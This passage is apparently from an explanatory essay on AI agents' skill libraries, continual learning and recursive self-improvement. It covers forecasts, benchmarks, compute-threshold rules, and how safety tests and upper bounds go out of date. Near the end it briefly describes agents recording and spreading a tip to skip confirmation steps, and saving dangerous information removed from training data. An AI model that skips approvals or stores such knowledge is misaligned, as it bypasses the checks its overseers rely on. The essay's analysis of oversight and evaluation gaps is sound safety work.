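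These comparisons mostly concern experience that is trained into a model's weights. An agent with a library can store a lesson after a single attempt, as Voyager did, but the lesson may be too general, like SkillOpt's rule about summary files.

### Can every agent use what one has learned?

A file is easy to copy to a million agents, but some lessons are hard to write down. In the June 2025 essay, Patel compares current methods to teaching the saxophone through written notes. A student makes one attempt, and at the first mistake the teacher sends the student away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. No student learns to play this way, however good the notes become.

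A library of written skills works much like those notes. Patel thinks text may be enough for software, which is already text, but not for most other work. Even in software, he found that Claude Code would undo an improvement they had worked out together, because the session summary left out why they had made it.

Training could pass on skills that are hard to describe. The researcher Beren Millidge suggested to Patel that specialised agents might do different jobs and bring what they learned back to a central model, which would train on all of it in batches. Greenblatt also disputes that this would be unlike human learning. He thinks people mostly learn at work by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which reinforcement learning could imitate. In his view, AI is worse than people at judging its own work and learns less from each experience, but it is improving at both.

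Repeated training on new experience currently has a cost. Patel discussed this with Millidge, John Schulman of Thinking Machines and Charlie O'Neill of Baseten in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026). 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, a Chinese report on the discussion, gives O'Neill's example of Composer, Cursor's coding model. Every five hours, the developers test an updated version on an internal benchmark, release it if it has improved, and otherwise discard it.

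O'Neill said that when developers make hundreds of small updates for a single company or task, the model starts to lose general abilities. This happens when the model learns by copying examples or another model's outputs. Reinforcement learning changes the weights less, so it preserves more of those abilities but adds little new knowledge. Millidge added that a model trained indefinitely eventually stops improving, which is why companies still start again with new base models. All three expected the time between new versions to fall from months to days and eventually hours.

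Privacy may also limit copying. Companies are often least willing to share the lessons learned from their own code, and agents don't normally carry what they learn from one customer to another.

### Do the lessons have to transfer?

Stored skills help most on new instances of familiar tasks, and there is almost no evidence that they help on new kinds of task. Patel's December 2025 essay explains why this matters for ordinary jobs. A biologist described examining slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that a company could easily train a model to do that. Patel answered that each laboratory prepares its slides differently and each job contains many such small tasks, so building separate training for each would be uneconomic.

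Optimists give two replies. One is that companies can afford to train for common tasks, even very inefficiently, because they pay once and use the result in billions of sessions. The other, which Patel sets out in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next paradigm*, is that enough practice on long tasks will teach general habits, such as continuing to make progress for weeks despite errors and ambiguity.

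Some forecasters argue that lessons don't need to transfer between tasks if AI can learn each new task on its own. AI companies can already train a model to match the best people in many well-defined fields by making practice tasks and training it on them. If an AI could do this without people, it could apply the method to whatever the model still failed at, including parts of the method itself. These forecasters think this could start a takeoff, a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI capability.

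The argument depends on AI being able to make good practice tasks for almost anything. For many jobs, companies have neither suitable data nor a reliable way to score the results, and they might have to deploy agents in real work to get them. A weaker system that only adapted an agent to its workplace could be worth a lot of money without starting a takeoff.

### Do the gains level off?

Patel also expected diminishing returns from using more agents. Each of the first 1,000 AI consultants would learn a lot, but the next 1,000 would learn less, and the millionth might see nothing important that the others had missed. He suggested that the gains might follow a power law in the number of agents, *n*. For example, if the error rate were proportional to *n*^−0.2, going from 1,000 agents to a million would cut errors by a factor of only about four.

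The ratio of each cycle's gain to the one before, *r*, would then be below 1 unless the number of agents grew very quickly. But more experience of the same job is only one source of progress. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that a shortage of good data would slow every stage of AI progress by about the same proportion. For example, if three successive advances that would have taken 12, 8 and 5.3 months each take 50% longer, they take 18, 12 and 8 months, so progress still accelerates.

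The result depends on the delay factor staying the same. If the factor is instead multiplied by 1.5 with each advance, the three advances take 12 × 1.5, 8 × 1.5² and 5.3 × 1.5³ months, or about 18 months each, and there is no acceleration. This could happen if data for advanced skills become steadily harder to produce.

*Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion* (2025) compares how fast AI software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. If software efficiency doubles every 12 months while effort doubles every 18, each doubling of efficiency takes two thirds of a doubling of effort. Once AI does the research, a doubling of efficiency lets the same computers do twice as much research. That is more than the next doubling requires, so each doubling comes sooner than the last. If efficiency had doubled only every 24 months, each doubling would supply less effort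 than the next one required, and progress would slow. The paper finds that efficiency has probably grown faster than effort, which suggests that progress would accelerate.

More AI researchers may not help if they lack the computing power to test their ideas. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) points out that some breakthroughs, including the transformer (the design behind today's language models), show their benefits only at large scale. An automated researcher limited to small experiments could therefore test a good idea and reject it. O'Neill also raised the possibility that progress might at some point require an entirely new method that the AI systems of the time can't invent.

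### Do the skills include AI research?

*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, November 2026) argues that AI research suits AI even better than mathematics does. AI systems have solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, without showing much ability to ask deep new questions. This limits them in mathematics, where researchers care about new concepts as well as answers. But AI companies mostly want to know whether a change makes training cheaper or the model better, and they can find out by running it.

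Cindy Wu objected that someone first has to decide what to measure, and that turning a vague aim into a measure a model can't game is most of the work. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) answers that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, and whether a model that has read nothing written after 1700 can work out general relativity.

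Patel also cites a study he funded that compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress than better designs, and most of the improvement in data came from filtering it and generating synthetic text. AI researchers can do both without being experts in the subjects the text covers.

Choosing what to work on may be harder to automate. O'Neill's example is the origin of the GPT models. Alec Radford at OpenAI turned to predicting the next token in large amounts of text while DeepMind was pursuing intelligence through games, and no existing measure showed that this was the right choice. Schulman said that defining what people want from AI would probably be the job they keep longest. He also said that a model that writes far more code than a person doesn't make a researcher 100 times as productive, because other parts of the work limit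 the pace. Even so, he expected AI to surpass the best human experts at all computer-based work in three to four years.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, draws a more cautious conclusion from similar observations. In *Lossy self-improvement* (Lambert, 2026), he argues that AI helps to improve itself but that this won't lead to a fast takeoff. In October, he wrote in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (Lambert, 2026) that he expected AI to become superhuman within a few years at the engineering needed to train models on many chips. He thinks this will make experiments much easier without making the models "dramatically different in nature".

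### Which route does the evidence concern?

The best-known evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from METR, an independent organisation that spent three months inside Anthropic. According to Patel, METR found that Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, "with substantial uncertainty". If that estimate is right, progress without AI assistance would have been about 1.2 times as fast as a year earlier.

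Anthropic redacted the evidence that METR found most useful, so outsiders can't check how METR reached the 80% figure. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) adds that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and had an interest in showing rapid progress.

These figures cover every use of AI in Anthropic's research, so skill libraries may have contributed little or a lot. invertedpassion emphasises a different cause: agents now help produce the practice tasks used in training. For example, an expert in corporate finance designs a simulated office with documents, spreadsheets and rules for scoring the result. Agents can speed up this design work, starting with the interview with the expert. Training on these tasks improves the model's weights, but the model is learning from tasks designed for training, not from experience that agents gained on the job.

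SICA, a coding agent that edits its own scaffold, raised its score on the bug-fixing benchmark SWE-bench from 17% to 53%. This is a large improvement from self-editing, but coding tasks are only part of AI research, and the result doesn't show that later edits became easier to find.

| Evidence | Route | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tam and colleagues' machine-learning agents | Library | Better upkeep of the library raised scores by 2–4% |
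| SICA | Scaffold | Score rose from 17% to 53% |
| *Hyperagents* | Scaffold | Changes made in two fields helped in a third |
| Composer | Weights | An update every five hours if test results improve |
| Small updates for one company or task | Weights | Loss of older abilities after hundreds of updates |
| METR at Anthropic | All uses of AI together | Progress about twice as fast |

There is little evidence for libraries, because Tam and colleagues' libraries each served a single task. Nobody has published a measurement of how much a shared library speeds up a whole research programme.

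### What forecasters now say about learning

In June 2025, Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as easily as a person in any white-collar role. He was sure this would be transformative when it happened, because one AI would in effect be learning every job at once. In December 2025, he thought human-level continual learning might take another 5 to 10 years. He found it very implausible that an automated researcher without a child's basic learning abilities could discover how to build a human-like learner.

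In November 2026, he wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. But in his reply to objections, he said that models still lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive at real jobs. His example was that GPT-6 can solve famous mathematical problems but can't be his video editor.

Patel used to think AI needed to learn like a person before it could transform research. He now expects AI with narrow research skills to produce as much progress in a single year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6, leading to more general systems. A commenter on his June 2025 essay had made much the same argument, predicting that flexible learning would arrive soon after AI automated AI research. So Patel's new forecast doesn't depend on skills accumulating in libraries.

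*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) records a discussion later that month between Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027, and that its need for so much data will then disappear fairly quickly.

Erdil doubts that better software alone can drive such rapid progress. For that to happen, AI would have to keep finding much more efficient ways to use a fixed supply of chips and real-world data, perhaps fitting ten years of progress into six months. He doesn't think the evidence justifies much confidence in this, and gives it a 10–20% chance over the next three years. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%.

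Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but he expects AI in 2027 to be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games store, and to control robots well enough to fold laundry at about human speed. Beating every game would not be enough to pass Patel's test of learning, which also measures how quickly an AI masters a game it has never seen.

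## How should tests and forecasts count skills gained after release?

People usually judge what AI agents can do now, or will be able to do next year, by benchmark scores. On most benchmarks, the agent starts every task with no stored skills, while an agent at work may have a library of skills built up over months. If that library helps, the agent can do more than its score suggests. If the library keeps growing, the gap can widen while the published score stays the same.

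### Tests that start with an empty library

SWE-bench Verified, a typical benchmark of this kind, has 500 problems from real software projects. For each one, the agent receives a description and the code from before the fix, and hidden tests check its solution. Nothing the agent learns on one problem carries over to the next.

*MemoryArena* (2026) points out that agent benchmarks typically consist of independent tasks that fit in one session, so agents don't need lasting memory. Scores on such benchmarks are easy to compare because they don't depend on task order or on what each agent did beforehand. But for the same reason, these benchmarks can't measure whether a library of skills learned on earlier tasks helps an agent.

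Some newer benchmarks do let agents carry experience from one task to the next. *MemoryArena* makes later tasks depend on earlier ones. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) arranges professional assignments in five-level ladders, linked by shared tools, data and knowledge. *PAST-Bench* (2026) tests whether an agent reuses what it stored earlier in a series of related tasks, and separates the model's contribution from that of the software around it. All three date from 2026, so they don't yet have the years of scores a forecaster needs to fit a trend.

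### What the 2025 forecast predicted

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) predicted agents' scores for January 2026 in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They used Elo ratings from a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. They fitted a straight line to the best models' ratings over time, then an S-shaped curve that converts ratings into benchmark scores.

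One study made separate forecasts for low and high elicitation, which is the effort developers put into drawing out a model's ability with better prompts, tools and extra attempts. The low forecast used results from 17 models run in the same simple agent, and the high forecast also used the best published scores. On SWE-bench Verified, the low forecast was 54% and the high forecast was 87%.

The gap is plausible, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with the simple agent and 62.2% with the best public one. The best agents often included prompts written for this benchmark, such as instructions for isolating a bug. These prompts work much like skills, except that people wrote them.

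By February 2026, the best score was 80.9%, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The high forecast was therefore about six points too high, although Pimpale and colleagues had warned that it might be too low because it ignored new ways to use more computation per answer. The 80.9% score doesn't test the low forecast, because that would require running models from January 2026 in the original simple agent.

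Faults in the benchmark may explain the miss. OpenAI examined 138 problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a function name that wasn't in the description. That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If no model could solve them, the highest possible score would be about 84%, but the forecast used a maximum of 100%.

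Models solved some of the faulty problems because they had seen the answers in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken too.

Even a perfect forecast of this kind would leave out libraries, because its only input is the model's release date. It predicts the same score for a model on release day and a year later. A forecast for agents with libraries also needs the library's age, or some other measure of how much experience went into it.

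### Counting skills as training compute

One way to compare a library with ordinary model progress is to ask how much extra training would have produced the same gain. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, introduced this measure for "post-training enhancements", such as giving a finished model a web browser. They call it the compute-equivalent gain and define it in four steps:

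1. Measure the performance of a model trained with an amount of computation C, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the performance of the same model with the enhancement.
3. Estimate C′, the computation needed to train a model that reaches the second score without the enhancement.
4. Divide C′ by C.

For example, Toolformer is a small model that can use tools such as a calculator and a search engine. On tests of factual knowledge and mathematics, it beat GPT-3, which took about 20 times as much computation to train. Toolformer's compute-equivalent gain on those tests is therefore more than 20.

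| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | Unchanged |
| Looking up similar text while predicting | Over 43 on one set of text, less on others | Up to 1.1 times as much |
| A few solved examples in the context | Over 26 on one set of language tests, less on others | 5 to 50 times as much |
| LATS, an agent that searches and learns from its mistakes | Over 10 on a coding benchmark | About 80 times as much |
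| Choosing the best of 100 solutions | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | 200 times as much |

Enhancements that required extra training typically took less than 1% of the computation used for the original training. Davidson and colleagues worked from other researchers' published results and don't have high confidence in any single estimate.

The same steps work for a library. Suppose an agent scores 50% with an empty library and 60% with a full one, and a model trained with four times the computation scores 60% with an empty library. The library's compute-equivalent gain is then 4. This doesn't make the library as useful as four times the training, because a library of spreadsheet skills might have a gain of 4 on spreadsheets and 1 (no gain) on medical questions, while more training would probably help with both.

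The figure can also change with model size. Davidson and colleagues found that many enhancements work only once a model is large enough.

Later evidence suggests that some of the 2023 figures would be too high for current models. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) reports that adding hand-designed structure, such as a search procedure or separate planners and workers, to a strong coding agent brought little benefit and often did harm. The paper's hypothesis is that companies now train models to work as coding agents, which teaches them what the added structure used to supply.

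Gains from further training can still be large. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which predicted text about equally well after their initial training but had capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights, so the comparison doesn't show what a library can add.

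### Why limits on training miss a growing library

Some AI rules apply only to models trained with more than a set number of operations, often 10²⁶. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (凤凰网, 2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer, including some that advanced the frontier. He attributed many recent gains to better algorithms and warned that this threshold could miss capable models. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵.

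backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, worries that this undermines international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters. A commenter replies that "most" models leaves room for the strongest ones to have used more.

A lower threshold would cover more models but still miss what an agent learns after release. A model does roughly two operations per weight for each token. If it uses 100 billion weights, a billion tokens of practice take about 2 × 10²⁰ operations, or two millionths of the 10²⁶ threshold. None of this counts as training anyway, because the weights don't change.

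Limits based on a model's prediction error have the same gap. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on common limits, based partly on how well a model predicts text after its initial training. They would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. In reply, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but pointed out that this measure leaves out reinforcement learning. It also leaves out skill libraries, because adding skills to a library doesn't change how well the model's weights predict text.

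Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support such limits as one measure among several. They note that Pachocki had already listed advances outside initial training as a problem. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that a limit on initial training would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning. Such a limit would also give them a reason to invest in skill libraries.

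Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would instead limit all the computation that companies spend on making AI more capable. They treat activities that use little computation as negligible, which would probably include writing and tidying skills. That seems reasonable for now, because there is little evidence that libraries speed up AI research, but it would be a mistake if a library that took little computation began to produce large gains.

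### How safety tests go out of date

*We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* describes how AI companies justify releasing a model partly by setting an upper bound on its risk. For example, if the model fails at the hardest steps of a cyberattack, the company may conclude that it can't carry out the whole attack. But an agent that fails at one step on release day might later learn it from ordinary network maintenance and store it as a skill. The original result would then no longer be an upper bound for that agent, though it would still be correct for an agent with an empty library.

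Testers already have trouble keeping up with the models themselves. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer", in which a company introduces protective measures before a model reaches the level considered dangerous. A buffer could also allow for the skills a library gains between tests. If a score of 60% would be dangerous and libraries add at most two points a month, a company that tests every three months should introduce the measures at 54%.

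Repeating a test requires a realistic library. Testers can't easily simulate months of work, and copies of real libraries may contain customers' private information. Each customer's library is also different, so passing a test with one doesn't mean an agent would pass with the others. Libraries that many agents share are the most important to test, because a fault in one affects every agent that uses it.

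In a shared library, the IBM agent's wrong guideline about page limits could have misled every agent at once. Bad habits could also spread. If one agent finds that skipping a confirmation step saves time and records this as a tip, other agents may start skipping the step too. An agent could also save dangerous information that the developer had removed from the model's training data.

Written skills have an advantage over weight changes because people can read them. A reviewer can search a library for instructions to skip approvals, compare this month's version with last month's, and restore the old one if something goes wrong. But a large library takes a long time to read, and Piao and colleagues' experiments suggest that reading an edit is a poor way to predict its effect. Developers might also switch to updating weights if that works better, and they would then lose this way to check what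 an agent has learned.

### A test with library snapshots

A researcher could measure how much a library adds over time by saving copies of it at several ages and testing them all on the same tasks. Existing studies use parts of this design.

*Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) comes closest. Its agent works through 12 rounds of repair tasks. After each decision about updating the memory, the researchers test the agent on the same fixed set of tasks, and at the end they test it on a separate set. The published totals imply only nine tasks in the first set and 18 in the second, all of familiar kinds. Dong and colleagues test every combination of their models, agent software, skills and memory, but on only four tasks.

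A fuller test could work like this:

1. **Snapshots.** Save the library of a working agent after 3, 6 and 12 months, along with the raw logs up to each date. Include an empty library for comparison.
2. **Held-out tasks.** Use about 400 private tasks, and report separate results for new instances of familiar tasks, harder combinations and new kinds of task.
3. **Frozen libraries.** Don't let the agent save anything during the test. In *Enabling Timely Guidance before Skill Retrieval* (2026), agents keep updating their memory while they take the test, which suits a study of continuous learning but would blur the difference between snapshots.
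4. **Matched computation.** Give every version the same total budget per task, including the cost of reading and building the library. If a library took 40 million tokens to build and will serve 2,000 tasks, the version without one gets an extra 20,000 tokens per task.
5. **Raw history.** Give another version the logs instead of the library, to find out whether consolidation adds anything.
6. **A new model.** Repeat everything with the base model's successor.

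The researcher should run all the snapshots in the same period, with the same tools. Otherwise, a change in the software could look like an effect of the library's age. These are invented results for such a test:

| What the agent has | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Empty library | 40% | 55% |
| 3-month library | 46% | 59% |
| 6-month library | 50% | 60% |
| 12-month library | 53% | 60% |
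| 12 months of raw logs | 49% | 58% |

With 400 tasks, chance typically moves the difference between two such scores by about 3.5 points. The 13-point gain from the old model's 12-month library would therefore be convincing, but the library's 4-point lead over the raw logs would not. Repeating the runs and comparing the versions task by task would help.

### How a forecaster would use the slope

The slope is the number of points the library adds per month. In the example, the old model's library adds two points a month for the first three months, but only half a point a month between months 6 and 12. Extending the early slope would predict a gain of 24 points after a year, almost twice the actual gain. The forecast therefore shouldn't extend far beyond the oldest snapshot.

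The forecaster also needs the new model's results. Suppose the usual trend predicts that next year's model will score 70% with an empty library. Adding the 13 points that the old model gained from its library would give 83%. But the new model gained only 5 points from the same library, which means the library lost much of its value when the model changed.

It is better to multiply the odds, the ratio of successes to failures, than to add 5 points, which would also be wrong if the next score were close to 100%. Using odds fits the kind of S-shaped curve that Pimpale and colleagues used. The library raised the new model's odds from 55:45 to 60:40, a factor of 1.23. If it multiplies the odds for next year's model by the same factor, a score of 70% becomes 74%, and 90% becomes 92%.

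A library that helps every new model by the same factor raises the forecast but doesn't make capability grow faster in the long run. Long-run growth speeds up only if the gain increases from one model to the next. The test therefore needs to measure the library at several ages and with more than one model, because a library can improve steadily for a year and still add less to each new model.

The trend for models with empty libraries can also change. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that its index of AI capabilities began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around when reasoning models appeared and companies began to rely more on reinforcement learning. A forecaster should therefore track scores with and without libraries separately. If only the scores with libraries start to rise faster, better base models can't be the whole explanation.
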